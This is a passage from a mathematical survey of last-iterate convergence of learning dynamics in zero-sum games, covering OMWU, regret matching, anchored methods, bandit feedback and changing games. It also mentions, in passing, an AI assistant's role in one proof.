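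$$\min_x \max_y\ f(x, y) + \frac{\mu}{2}\|x - \rho_x\|^2 - \frac{\mu}{2}\|y - \rho_y\|^2 .$$

This problem has exactly one solution, even if the original game has many equilibria. Each step now multiplies the players' squared distance to that solution by about $1 - 2\eta\mu$, while the noise still adds only $\eta^2\sigma^2$. The squared distance settles near $\eta\sigma^2/(2\mu)$, which a smaller step size reduces.

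The penalty introduces a bias, since the players approach the solution of the penalised game instead of the original. For $f = xy$ with anchor $(1, 0)$ and $\mu = 0.2$, the penalised solution is $(0.038, 0.192)$, at distance $0.196$ from the equilibrium. The remedy is to move the anchor to this solution and solve again. Without constraints, the solution $\hat z$ satisfies $\hat z = \rho - F(\hat z)/\mu$, which is a step of the proximal point method with step size $1/\mu$, so the anchors never move farther from any equilibrium. In the example, each round multiplies the distance by $0.196$, so three rounds reduce it from $1$ to $0.0075$.

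Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Perturbed Gradient Ascent for Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, obtain uniform rates for monotone games. In round $k$ they pull the players towards a weighted average of the latest anchor and the first one, with weights $k$ and $1$. The gap after $K$ rounds is of order $1/K$, provided that each round ends close enough to the solution of its penalised game.

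With exact gradients, convergence within a round is exponential, so a round takes only about $\ln T$ steps and the gap after $T$ steps is of order $\ln T/T$. With noise, the players need about $T^{6/7}$ steps per round to average out the errors. This leaves time for only $T^{1/7}$ rounds, so the expected gap is of order $T^{-1/7}$, up to a logarithm. Their previous method had rates of $T^{-1/2}$ with exact gradients and $T^{-1/10}$ with noise.

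### NashPG

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NashPG*, apply moving anchors to games too large to enumerate. Their theory concerns an idealised procedure that solves each penalised game exactly, with a Bregman divergence $D_\psi$ as the penalty and strength $\alpha$. If $\hat z$ is the solution for anchor $\rho$, then every equilibrium $z^*$ satisfies

$$D_\psi(z^*, \hat z) \le D_\psi(z^*, \rho) - D_\psi(\hat z, \rho).$$

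The proof takes two steps. Because $\hat z$ solves the penalised game,

$$\alpha \langle \nabla\psi(\hat z) - \nabla\psi(\rho),\ z^* - \hat z \rangle \ge \langle F(\hat z), \hat z - z^* \rangle \ge 0,$$

where the last inequality is the angle property of $F$. Expanding the three divergences shows that $D_\psi(z^*, \rho) - D_\psi(z^*, \hat z) - D_\psi(\hat z, \rho)$ equals the first inner product without the factor $\alpha$. So the divergence from every equilibrium falls in each round until the anchor is itself an equilibrium. For convergence to a single equilibrium the theorem also assumes that some equilibrium lies in the interior of the region where $\psi$ is differentiable. With entropy, that equilibrium must be fully mixed.

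NashPG, the practical algorithm, replaces the exact solution with a fixed number of policy-gradient updates. It adds to each player's objective a KL penalty towards a frozen copy of the policy, which it refreshes periodically. Several of the theorem's assumptions then fail. The equilibria may all lie on the boundary, the inner loop stops early, and the penalty at each decision point depends on how often play reaches that point, which the opponent influences. Yu and colleagues therefore claim no convergence guarantee for NashPG.

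NashPG was tested on seven games, from Kuhn poker with 12 information sets to Battleship with at least $10^{35}$, against four other methods that learn from sampled play. The most similar of these were magnetic mirror descent, which keeps its anchor fixed, and R-NaD, an earlier method with moving anchors. On the four games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, NashPG's was comparable to or lower than that of the other methods. Performance was worst with very weak and very strong penalties, and $\alpha = 0.2$ worked well on both poker games used for tuning.

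When the final policies played each other on the three largest games, NashPG won on average against every other method, but its margins over magnetic mirror descent in Liar's Dice and Battleship were within one standard deviation of zero. Replacing R-NaD's update rule with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, closed most of the gap to NashPG in the larger games but made R-NaD worse in the smallest ones. In large games, the quality of the inner optimiser therefore seems to matter at least as much as the form of the penalty.

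### Learning from one's own payoffs

Under bandit feedback, the players do not know the payoff matrix and learn from noisy samples. In each round, both sample an action from their current strategies, and each sees only the resulting payoff. The optimal rates for the gap are known in this setting, and they depend on whether a player also sees the opponent's action.

Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, show that converging to equilibrium makes learning harder. The minimiser picks a row of

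$$\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac23 - \varepsilon & \tfrac13 + \varepsilon \\ \tfrac13 & \tfrac23 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose entries are the chances of losing a unit, and doesn't know whether $\varepsilon$ is slightly positive or slightly negative. The maximiser's only equilibrium strategy is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ either way. Against it, both rows lose half the time, so the minimiser learns nothing about $\varepsilon$.

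If the maximiser deviates by $\delta_t$ in round $t$, the minimiser gains information of order $(\delta_t\varepsilon)^2$, and telling the two games apart requires total information of order one. If the gap is at most $t^{-a}$ in every round, then $\delta_t$ is at most of order $t^{-a}$, and the total information after $T$ rounds is at most of order $\varepsilon^2 T^{1-2a}$. The minimiser has to detect an $\varepsilon$ of order $T^{-a}$, which requires $1 - 4a \ge 0$, so the rate cannot be faster than $t^{-1/4}$.

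If only the expected gap has to be small, the players can explore widely in a few random rounds. Suppose they deviate by a constant amount with probability $t^{-a}$. The same calculation then gives $1 - 3a \ge 0$, so the best possible rate is $t^{-1/3}$. A simple algorithm achieves this rate. The players use a shared random number to explore together with probability about $t^{-1/3}$, and otherwise play their best current estimate. After $t$ rounds they have explored about $t^{2/3}$ times, which yields an estimate with a gap of order $t^{-1/3}$.

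Seeing the opponent's action removes the obstacle, because the players can then estimate each entry of the matrix. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*, obtain a gap of order $d^2/\sqrt t$ with high probability, for $d$ actions per player. The hard part is that judging a good pair of actions can require trying bad ones. In the game

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & -\varepsilon \\ 0 & \varepsilon & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

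the third row and third column together have a gap of only $2\varepsilon$. To learn $\varepsilon$, the players must sometimes combine the second row with the third column or the reverse, and these pairs have gaps above $1$. The algorithm keeps a small probability on every action through a logarithmic penalty and re-solves the estimated game only about $\ln t$ times in $t$ rounds.

*Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) improves the gap to order $\sqrt{d/t}$, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound.

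| Observed in each round | Guarantee for the last iterate | Best possible dependence on $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | in expectation | $t^{-1/3}$ |
| Own payoff | with high probability | $t^{-1/4}$ |
| Own payoff and opponent's action | with high probability | $t^{-1/2}$ |

Average strategies reach a rate of $t^{-1/2}$ even in the first two cases. The optimal algorithms are not yet practical at their theoretical settings. Zhang's algorithm runs in phases that each halve the guaranteed gap. With ten actions and 90% confidence, the first phase lasts at least 40 million rounds and lowers the guaranteed gap from 2, which every pair of strategies satisfies, to 1.

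Bounding the gap through the KL divergence gives a weaker rate. An earlier algorithm had a rate of $T^{-1/4}$ for the divergence, but the gap is bounded only by the square root of the divergence. Fiegel and colleagues note that this guarantees only a gap of order $T^{-1/8}$.

### Preference games

Training a language model on human preferences can also be a zero-sum game, played on a preference matrix like the one described earlier. If the payoff is the probability that people prefer one player's response to the other's, minus one half, swapping the players reverses its sign, so the value of the game is zero. An equilibrium exists even when preferences are cyclic. For example, if people prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, each 60% of the time, each player chooses all three equally often at equilibrium.

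Hait and colleagues name preference learning as an application, as does Zhang. Last-iterate guarantees are attractive there because averaging is burdensome for language models too, as Abe and colleagues point out. The training program generates both responses, so it always has access to the opponent's action, and the faster $t^{-1/2}$ rate applies.

These theorems apply to choosing from a fixed list of $d$ responses, and they require a number of comparisons that grows at least linearly with $d$. A 100-word answer from a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about $10^{470}$ responses, so the bounds give no useful guarantee for a model that writes freely. They are more useful when a system picks from a short list of candidate answers. Hait and colleagues ran their experiments on security games, not language models.

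### Games that change

If payoffs change during learning, the equilibrium set moves too, and the distance to it can jump even when the players keep the same strategies. In the game $A_\delta$, a change of $0.002$ in one payoff moved the equilibrium by $0.7$. Any guarantee about this distance therefore has to assume limits on how the game changes.

In *Classic but Everlasting*, Chen and Yu (2025) study games that change from round to round but converge to a fixed game. The operator in round $t$ is $F + G_t$, where $F$ is monotone and the disturbance $G_t$ tends to zero. The target is the equilibrium set of the limiting game. On a bounded set, each disturbance changes the squared distance to the target by at most a constant times $\eta\|G_t\|$, where $\eta$ is the step size, so their total effect is finite if $\sum_t \|G_t\|$ is finite.

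They carry this through for the tangent residual, which extragradient no longer lowers at every step but raises only by a limited amount. For extragradient and the optimistic method on bounded sets, the residual after $T$ steps is of the order of the largest of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T}, \qquad \Big(\sum_{t \ge T/2} \max\|G_t\|\Big)^{1/2}, \qquad \max\|G_T\|.$$

If the disturbance shrinks like $1/t^2$, the usual $1/\sqrt T$ rate still holds. If it shrinks like $t^{-1.5}$, the guarantee weakens to $T^{-1/4}$, and if it shrinks like $1/t$, the theorem gives no guarantee because the sum is infinite.

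Suppose the payoff of a periodic game alternates between $xy$ and $-xy$, so that the origin is the equilibrium in every round. OGDA estimates each gradient from the previous round, where the payoff had the opposite sign, so its estimate always has the wrong sign. The squared distance to the equilibrium grows by a factor of about $1 + 3\eta^2$ per step, compared with about $1 + \eta^2$ for plain GDA. With $\eta = 0.1$, OGDA's distance more than quadruples in 100 steps. Extragradient computes both of its gradients in the current game and converges as it would in a fixed game.

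*Last-iterate Convergence of Heterogeneous Learning in Time-Varying Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which only one player learns. The learner uses mirror descent, the family that includes gradient descent and MWU, with shrinking steps, while the opponent best-responds in every round. The payoff matrix is $A_t$ plus a disturbance that fades like $t^{-p}$. $A_t$ may keep changing as long as the distance from a single fixed strategy to the learner's equilibrium set for $A_t$ shrinks like $t^{-q}$. Periodic games in which the learner's optimal strategies are the same in every round satisfy this condition with distance zero.

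For steps proportional to $t^{-0.6}$, the theorem requires $p$ and $q$ to exceed $0.4$. The learner's worst-case loss above the value of the current game then shrinks faster than $t^{-0.4}$. The theorem allows much larger disturbances than those of Chen and Yu, but its guarantee covers only one of the two players. In a simulation of a random $100 \times 200$ game with a fading disturbance, the loss shrank with decaying steps but did not converge with a constant step.

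### Why practitioners report exploitability

Yu and colleagues prove that a divergence falls, and then measure exploitability in their experiments. Measuring exploitability is the usual practice, because the distance to the equilibrium set cannot be computed when the set is unknown. Piliouras and colleagues could plot the distance only because they had computed the set before each run.

Computing exploitability requires only the current policies and a best response to each. Exploitability is also measured in units that matter to a player, such as chips per hand. Unlike distance to the Nash equilibrium set, it doesn't depend on whether a strategy is written in sequence form or as action probabilities. The distance between the weights of two neural networks is even less meaningful, because very different weights can produce the same play.

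In the largest games, the exact best response is also infeasible to compute. Yu and colleagues then train a new opponent against the frozen policy and report how much it wins. This opponent may not find the best response, so its winnings are only a lower bound on exploitability, and a policy can look safe because its opponent was trained badly. Matches between finished policies are a useful check, but they don't measure exploitability. A player who always plays rock beats one who always plays scissors, yet both are as exploitable as a player can be.

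## Reaching the set and settling on one equilibrium, 2019 to 2026

When exploitability tends to zero, the strategies approach the equilibrium set. If the set has more than one point, they may still move along it forever, because exploitability is zero at every equilibrium. Proving that they settle on one equilibrium takes a further argument, which first appeared in 2026 for OMWU without a uniqueness assumption and for regret matching without a step size.

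### Drifting along the set

Take again $f(x, y) = x_1 y$ with all variables between $-1$ and $1$, whose equilibria are the points $(0, x_2, 0)$, and consider the sequence

$$z_t = \big(1/t,\ \sin(\ln t),\ 0\big).$$

The duality gap and the distance to $\mathcal{Z}^*$ are both $1/t$, but $x_2$ never stops swinging between $1$ and $-1$. It comes close to $1$ around step 5, to $-1$ around step 111, to $1$ around step 2,576 and to $-1$ around step 59,600, with each swing taking about 23 times as long as the one before. A single step changes $x_2$ by at most $1/t$, so the steps shrink to zero and their squares have a finite sum, but the total distance travelled is infinite.

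Gradient methods don't behave like this on $x_1 y$, because the gradient in $x_2$ is zero. The sequence shows only that a proof needs more than a vanishing gap and vanishing steps. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2023) stress this point in *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret Matching Algorithms in Games*.

On a closed and bounded strategy set, the distance to $\mathcal{Z}^*$ tends to zero exactly when the gap does, so switching from the gap to the distance does not help. Suppose the gap tended to zero while the distance kept returning above some $\varepsilon > 0$. Those strategies would have a cluster point at distance at least $\varepsilon$ from $\mathcal{Z}^*$. The gap is continuous, so it would be zero at that point and the point would be an equilibrium, a contradiction. On unbounded sets the equivalence can fail. Let the minimiser choose $(a, b)$ with $b \ge 1$, and let the objective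 be $a^2/b$, whatever the maximiser does. The equilibria have $a = 0$, and at $(n, n^3)$ the gap is $1/n$ but the distance is $n$.

The strategies cannot keep drifting along the equilibrium set if their step lengths have a finite sum, as they do when the steps shrink exponentially. They also cannot keep drifting if their distance to every equilibrium never increases, up to a vanishing correction, which is how Popov's proof ends. OMWU has this second property when distance is measured by KL divergence. The hard part of its proof comes earlier, in showing that the cluster points are equilibria.

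### Where Popov's proof breaks for OMWU

With KL in place of the squared distance, Popov's potential still never rises, and the movement per step still tends to zero. Popov then takes limits on both sides of the update. For OMWU the minimiser's update reads

$$\ln x_{t+1,i} - \ln x_{t,i} = -\eta\,g_{t,i} - c_t,$$

where $g_{t,i}$ is the cost of action $i$ and $c_t$ is the same for every action. If the left-hand side tends to zero, all costs must become equal, as they should at an equilibrium. For an action whose probability has a positive limit, it does. For an action that is dying out, it need not. When a probability rises from $10^{-10}$ to $1.05 \times 10^{-10}$, the strategy has barely moved, but the logarithm has grown by $0.05$. The player may be stuck near a corner while a better action grows by 5% per step from almost nothing.

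V. V. Semenov extended Popov's proof to general Bregman divergences in 2017, but the extended proof has a gap. It assumes that the gradient of the regulariser $\psi$ changes by a vanishing amount whenever the strategies do, which is true only if that gradient is continuous up to the boundary. The gradient of entropy contains $\ln x_i$, which tends to minus infinity at the boundary. Orabona also finds what seems to be the same gap in a 2019 paper by Mertikopoulos and colleagues on optimistic mirror descent. Repairing that proof in the obvious way would show only that the actions still in use are equally good.

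### Orabona's theorem

Orabona proved in June 2026 that OMWU converges to a single equilibrium whenever $f$ is convex-concave with a Lipschitz gradient, both players use mixed strategies, every action starts with positive probability and $\eta < 1/(3L)$. The proof does not require a unique equilibrium, a bilinear payoff or a start near a solution. The constant $L$ bounds the largest change in any payoff relative to the change in strategy, measured by the sum of absolute differences. In a matrix game, $L$ is at most the largest absolute payoff, so any $\eta$ below $1/3$ works in matching pennies. The 2018 proof needed $\eta \le 0.00024$ for that game.

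The new part of the proof concerns the boundary. Let $\bar z$ be a cluster point, and call an action neglected if $\bar z$ gives it probability zero although it would do strictly better against $\bar z$ than the actions in use. If no actions are neglected, $\bar z$ is an equilibrium, so suppose some are. Let $r(z)$ be the total probability that the two players give the neglected actions at $z$. Then $r$ is zero at $\bar z$ and positive at every step of the run.

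Near $\bar z$ each update multiplies the probability of a neglected action by at least some factor $\rho > 1$. Such growth uses up movement. If the total probability of a group of actions rises from $p$ to $q \ge \rho p$, the KL divergence of the new strategy from the old is at least

$$\Big(\ln\rho - 1 + \frac1\rho\Big)\,q.$$

Popov's argument bounds the total movement over the whole run, so the values of $r(z'_t)$ at the trial points have a finite sum over all steps the players spend near $\bar z$.

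This is not yet a contradiction. The players might come near $\bar z$, leave as the neglected actions grow, let them shrink again elsewhere, and return. OMWU's loops on the game $A_\delta$ look much like this for a long time. Orabona rules it out by showing that a sufficiently late and close visit never ends. The trick is to use the one-step inequality with $\bar z$ as the comparison point, without knowing that $\bar z$ is an equilibrium. The proof can then no longer drop the term $-\eta\langle F(z'_t), z'_t - \bar z\rangle$, since it may be positive. But $\bar z$ is an equilibrium of the smaller game without the neglected actions, and $z'_t$ lies within $2r(z'_t)$ of that smaller game. The term is therefore at most a constant times $r(z'_t)$:

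$$\mathrm{KL}(\bar z, z_{t+1}) \le \mathrm{KL}(\bar z, z_t) + \eta C\, r(z'_t) + \eta L\, \mathrm{KL}(z_t, z'_{t-1}).$$

Both error terms have finite sums near $\bar z$. After a late enough visit, the remaining errors are together too small to carry the players away, so they stay near $\bar z$ forever. If there were neglected actions, their probabilities would then grow by a factor of $\rho$ at every step and exceed any bound, which contradicts their being small near $\bar z$, so there are none.

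Popov's last step now works because of the order of the arguments in KL. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\bar z, z_t)$ sums only over actions that $\bar z$ plays, and the probabilities of those actions converge to positive limits along the subsequence. The divergence therefore tends to zero along the subsequence, and because it converges along the whole run, its limit is zero.

Orabona had tried to prove this on and off since 2022 and always got stuck on the unused actions. At first, two versions of ChatGPT suggested the right approach but failed to carry it out. Orabona then wrote up everything known about the problem, including the one-step inequality with an arbitrary comparison point, and gave that document to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a few simple prompts, which led to the boundary argument. The one-step inequality is easy to derive, but proofs rarely use it because one of its terms may have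 the wrong sign. Orabona speculates that models might prove more if they first generated possibly useful lemmas before attempting the main proof.

The theorem has no rate, which is consistent with OMWU's slow runs on $A_\delta$.

### Regret matching

Poker programs mostly use neither gradients nor exponential weights but regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, or its variant regret matching⁺. With $R$ for the minimiser's running totals of regret and $Q$ for the maximiser's, regret matching⁺ is the rule

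$$R_{t+1} = \big[R_t + f(x_t, y_t)\mathbf{1} - A y_t\big]_+, \qquad Q_{t+1} = \big[Q_t + A^\top x_t - f(x_t, y_t)\mathbf{1}\big]_+,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones, and $x_{t+1}$ and $y_{t+1}$ are $R_{t+1}$ and $Q_{t+1}$ divided by the sums of their entries.

The rule has no step size to choose. If all payoffs double, all totals double and the strategies stay the same. This is convenient in poker, where a solver runs a separate copy of the rule at every decision point and the stakes vary enormously between them. This method, counterfactual regret minimisation, was used in Cepheus, which nearly solved two-player limit Texas hold'em in 2015, and Libratus, which beat professionals at the no-limit game.

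Cai and colleagues tested the last iterate of regret matching⁺ on

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & -3 \\ 0 & 3 & -4 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose only equilibrium is $x^* = (\tfrac1{12}, \tfrac1{12}, \tfrac56)$ and $y^* = (\tfrac13, \tfrac5{12}, \tfrac14)$. After 100,000 rounds of regret matching⁺ the gap was still around $0.1$. Two common refinements also failed. One is prediction, which counts the latest regrets twice, as optimism does for gradients. The other is alternation, in which the second player updates after seeing the first player's new strategy. The combination of the two converged quickly, and nobody has proved why. For plain regret matching⁺ they did prove convergence if the game has a strict equilibrium, one where each player's strategy is the only best response to the other's, but that excludes every game in which players must randomise.

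### A larger set of solutions

The distance argument doesn't transfer directly because regret matching moves the totals, and the strategies are only their directions. An equilibrium $(x^*, y^*)$ corresponds to all pairs of totals $(a x^*, b y^*)$ with $a, b > 0$. Write $G$ for the vector of regrets with the sign reversed, which is the operator that the totals move against. Each player's regrets, weighted by the current strategy, sum to zero, so $G$ is at right angles to the totals themselves. Therefore

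$$\big\langle G,\ (R, Q) - (a x^*, b y^*)\big\rangle = b\,f(x, y^*) - a\,f(x^*, y) + (a - b)\,f(x, y).$$

When $a = b$, the last term vanishes and the rest is non-negative, as in gradient play, but when $a \ne b$ the sum can have either sign. The totals can therefore move closer to every point $(a x^*, a y^*)$ while moving away from other solutions.

Cai and colleagues handle this for two smoothed variants, one running extragradient on the totals and the other an optimistic method. Both keep each player's totals summing to at least 1, because otherwise tiny changes in small totals can cause large changes in the strategy. As usual, the steps tend to zero and every cluster point is a solution. If a cluster point $(R, Q)$ has $a = b$, it can serve as the comparison point, and the whole sequence converges to it. In their experiments, however, the limit often had $a \ne b$.

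So they look at several cluster points at once. Any two of them are equally far from each point $(a x^*, a y^*)$ with $a \ge 1$, because the distance to such a point converges. They combine this for different equilibria and use the fact that pairing optimal strategies from different equilibria gives another equilibrium. This shows that the difference $a - b$ has opposite signs and equal size at any two distinct cluster points. Three distinct cluster points would force all the differences to be zero, which is the easy case. Exactly two are also impossible, since a sequence with vanishing steps cannot keep jumping between two separate points, so there is only one cluster point.

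The variants also have a uniform $1/\sqrt T$ rate for the best iterate, and restarting gives a linear rate for the last iterate. Whenever the length of the trial step falls below a threshold, the algorithm restarts by rescaling the totals to sum to 1, and it halves the threshold for the next restart. The proof uses the error bound $\mathrm{dist} \le \kappa(A)\,\mathrm{Gap}$, but running the algorithm doesn't require the value of $\kappa(A)$. It does require a step size suited to the payoffs, whereas one of the attractions of regret matching is that it needs no step size.

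### Norm saturation

The scale-invariant variant from 2025 keeps that attraction. Before each prediction, it shifts all of a player's regrets by the same amount, chosen so that the prediction leaves the length of the regret vector unchanged. As a result, the length never falls between rounds. A change of a given size turns a longer vector less, so the inverse of the length acts as a step size that adjusts automatically.

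Li and Huang explain the convergence of the extragradient version by what they call norm saturation, meaning that the lengths rise to finite limits in every matrix game. The squared lengths grow by at most a constant times the squared distances between the trial strategies and the final ones. Over the run, those squared distances add up to at most a constant times the lengths. The squared lengths are therefore at most a constant plus a multiple of the lengths, so the lengths must be bounded.

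With the lengths under control, a new monotone quantity takes the place of the distance. For any equilibrium $(x^*, y^*)$, consider

$$P_t = \langle x^*, R_t\rangle + \langle y^*, Q_t\rangle.$$

In each round the first term grows by at least $f(x_t, y_t) - f(x^*, y_t)$ and the second by at least $f(x_t, y^*) - f(x_t, y_t)$. The shift and the resetting of negative totals can only add to this. The realised payoff cancels, leaving

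$$P_{t+1} - P_t \ge f(x_t, y^*) - f(x^*, y_t) \ge 0.$$

$P_t$ is also bounded, because the lengths are, so it converges. Now let $(\bar x, \bar y)$ be the strategies at a cluster point, which an earlier step of the proof shows to be an equilibrium, and consider

$$\|R_t\|\,\|\bar x\| - \langle \bar x, R_t\rangle + \|Q_t\|\,\|\bar y\| - \langle \bar y, Q_t\rangle.$$

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this quantity is never negative, and it is zero only if $R_t$ points along $\bar x$ and $Q_t$ along $\bar y$. Every part of it converges, so the whole quantity converges, and its limit is zero because it tends to zero along the subsequence. The strategies therefore converge to $(\bar x, \bar y)$. Nguyen and colleagues devised this argument for alternating updates, and Li and Huang adapted it.

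$P_t$ also never decreases in plain regret matching⁺, but the vectors can grow without bound, so there are no limiting lengths to compare $P_t$ with.

### The local rate and its tests

Near a unique equilibrium, Li and Huang also obtain the speed. Once the players are close, the totals of all unused actions drop to zero in one round and stay there. Let $B$ be the payoff matrix of the remaining actions with the value of the game subtracted from every entry, and let $\eta_\infty$ be 1 divided by the square root of the product of the two limiting sums $\sum_i R_i$ and $\sum_j Q_j$. If $\eta_\infty$ times the largest singular value of $B$ is below 1, each round multiplies the distance to the limit by about

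$$\max_\sigma \sqrt{1 - \eta_\infty^2\sigma^2 + \eta_\infty^4\sigma^4},$$

where $\sigma$ runs over the non-zero singular values of $B$. This is the factor for extragradient on $f = xy$, with $\eta_\infty\sigma$ as the step size.

The condition on $\eta_\infty$ is an assumption about where the lengths stop growing. Li and Huang prove that limits violating it repel almost all nearby runs that use the same actions, and they conjecture that the lengths then keep growing until the condition holds. The $3 \times 3$ games with payoff matrix $uu^\top + \lambda vv^\top$, where $u = (1, -1, -1)$ and $v = (0, 1, -1)$, illustrate this. In exact arithmetic the second and third actions always have equal totals, and the limit violates the condition once $\lambda$ exceeds about $2.05$. On a computer, rounding errors break the tie. For $\lambda = 2.5$ the run left the symmetric path after 50 steps, and the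 product that must stay below 1 ended at $0.75$ instead of $1.22$.

They tested the theory on 216 random games with 5 to 50 actions per player. They could resolve the limit numerically in 184 of these games, and all 184 satisfied the condition. The one closest to violating it had a product of $0.9985$. The other 32 games reached a gap of exactly zero in finitely many rounds. In the 155 games with a measurable rate, the median ratio of predicted to measured rate was $1.000$, and the ratio was between $0.984$ and $1.016$ in four fifths of them.

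The theorem does not cover poker, because poker's equilibria are not unique. Li and Huang wrote Kuhn poker as a $27 \times 64$ matrix of complete plans, and the formula still predicted the measured rate to within half a percent. The gap shrinks by a factor of $0.950$ per round, so it halves about every 14 rounds. For a four-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, with 7,808 plans per player, the gap halves about every 67 rounds. There is no theorem for running the algorithm separately at each decision point, as real solvers do. The evidence for that case is a close correlation between the logarithms of the gap and of the squared regret updates, $0.998$ on Kuhn poker and $0.997$ on Leduc poker. Proving a rate for games with many equilibria remains an open problem.

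### Who moves first

Practical solvers almost always alternate the players' updates, but the theory has mostly treated simultaneous updates, where payoff terms cancel and the two players' regrets add up to the gap of the average strategies. Under alternation, the players measure their regret against different pairs of strategies, which leaves an extra term of uncertain sign in the sum. Nguyen and colleagues count every strategy twice, once against the opponent's strategy before the opponent's update and once against the strategy after it, so that the terms cancel again up to a bounded remainder.

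They apply this to the scale-invariant method and to a new one, half prediction, which counts the latest regrets one and a half times instead of twice. Both converge to a single equilibrium in every matrix game under alternating updates. The squared gaps have a finite sum over the whole run, so the best iterate has a gap of order $1/\sqrt T$, with a constant that depends on the game. Half prediction lets the length of the regret vector fall. What never falls is the corrected quantity

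$$\|R_t\|^2 - \tfrac12\|R_t - R_{t-1}\|^2,$$

another case of a squared length that becomes monotone with the right correction. Among all fixed amounts of prediction, one half is the only one for which their condition on the individual learner always holds. That doesn't prove that other amounts fail. In three games, however, smaller amounts left the last iterate oscillating after a billion rounds, while half prediction reached the limit of numerical precision.

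Their clearest result on the order of moves uses rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action that loses 4 to the first action and 3 to the other two. In the only equilibrium, both players choose the first three actions equally often. Both start with all four actions equally likely, and after one simultaneous round of half prediction both play $(0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0)$. Neither uses the fourth action again, so its only effect is to push them off the equilibrium. From then on they make identical moves, and the gap eventually stays above any number less than $1/\sqrt3 \approx 0.58$, the smallest gap on the circle around the equilibrium that touches the three edges of the triangle of strategies. With alternating updates, the same rule from the same start converges to the equilibrium.

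| Method | Simultaneous updates | Alternating updates |
|---|---|---|
| Regret matching⁺ | fails on the $3 \times 3$ game (numerically) | fails on the $3 \times 3$ game (numerically) |
| With full prediction | fails on the $3 \times 3$ game (numerically) | converges on the $3 \times 3$ game, no proof |
| With half prediction | fails on the $4 \times 4$ game (proved) | one equilibrium |
| Scale-invariant | converges to the equilibrium set | one equilibrium |
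| Scale-invariant, extragradient | one equilibrium | not studied in these papers |

Nguyen and colleagues then compared half prediction with five leading solvers on 15 sequential games, from Kuhn poker to endgames of no-limit hold'em, all with alternating updates. They counted the iterations each solver took to reach an exploitability of $10^{-3}$, $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-9}$. Half prediction needed fewer iterations than full prediction, until then the strongest method on most non-poker games, in 20 cases, more in 6 and the same number in 7. It did worse on Battleship, and an older method that discounts early regrets was fastest on the hold'em endgames. As with the poker tests of Li and Huang, the convergence theorem covers matrix games but not the solver that applies the rule at every decision point.

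### Which equilibrium

These theorems prove that a limit exists but do not identify it. In an unconstrained bilinear game $f(x, y) = x^\top A y$, the equilibria are the pairs with $A^\top x = 0$ and $Ay = 0$. Every OGDA step is orthogonal to this set, so the limit must be the projection of the starting point onto it, as it was for Fejér monotone sequences with flat equilibrium sets.

De Montbrun and Renault (2022), in *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games*, prove that OGDA does converge for every matrix if $\eta < 1/(\sqrt3\,\|A\|)$, and that above this limit some starting points diverge. The step size and the initial "previous" strategies that OGDA requires affect the path but not its end. For

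$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

the optimal strategies are the vectors with two equal entries, so from $x = (0.9, 0.3)$ the minimiser always ends at $(0.6, 0.6)$. For $\eta < 1/(2\|A\|)$, the distance to the limit shrinks by the factor

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\Big(1 + \sqrt{1 - 4\eta^2\sigma^2}\Big)}$$

per step, where $\sigma$ is the smallest non-zero singular value of $A$. No smaller factor works for all starting points. In the example $\sigma = \|A\| = 2$, and with $\eta = 0.2$ the factor is $0.894$.

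The same results cover payoffs with added linear terms, provided that an equilibrium exists. If none exists, OGDA diverges.

Constraints can change the answer. In the game $A_\delta$ at $\delta = 0$, the minimiser's optimal strategy is $(1, 0)$ and the maximiser's are all $(q, 1 - q)$ with $q \le \tfrac12$. If both players start at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, the nearest equilibrium differs only in the minimiser's strategy. In continuous time, however, gradient play stays at a constant distance from that equilibrium, because its two losses are zero throughout. The strategies follow a quarter circle around it and stop at the far end of the equilibrium set, where $y = (0, 1)$.

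The KL divergence from the nearest equilibrium likewise stays constant under the continuous form of MWU, so here $x_1\sqrt{y_1y_2}$ stays at its initial value of $\tfrac14$. As $x_1$ rises to $1$, $y_1y_2$ falls to $\tfrac1{16}$, so the maximiser ends at about $(0.067, 0.933)$.

The step size can also affect which equilibrium the players reach. In matching pennies with a duplicated heads action, let Odd again start at $(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$ and Even at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. Under OMWU, Odd converges to the KL projection, $(0.375, 0.125, 0.5)$, for every step size that Orabona's theorem allows. Under OGDA, Odd does not reach the Euclidean projection, $(0.45, 0.05, 0.5)$, because OGDA preserves the difference between the first two probabilities only while both are positive. As the players spiral, the second probability stays at zero for a while and the difference shrinks. Odd ends at about $(0.41,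 0.09, 0.5)$ with $\eta = 0.1$, and at about $(0.37, 0.13, 0.5)$ with very small steps.

All equilibrium strategies guarantee a player the value of the game, but their payoffs differ when the opponent makes a mistake. In the game with $\delta = 0$, if the minimiser wrongly plays the second row, a maximiser at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ receives only the value, $\tfrac12$, while a maximiser at $(0, 1)$ receives $1$.

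## Games that are not zero-sum, 2010 to 2026

The zero-sum structure of a min-max problem makes the equilibrium set convex and ensures that gradient play never moves away from any equilibrium. If each player has its own payoff, the equilibria can be scattered points or form a loop. In some such games, no continuous dynamics can reach the equilibrium set from every starting point without the distance to it ever increasing.

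### Two drivers on a narrow road

Take again the two drivers who meet on a narrow road. Each receives 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 if they collide. If they keep right with probabilities $a$ and $b$, each expects

$$u(a, b) = ab + (1 - a)(1 - b).$$

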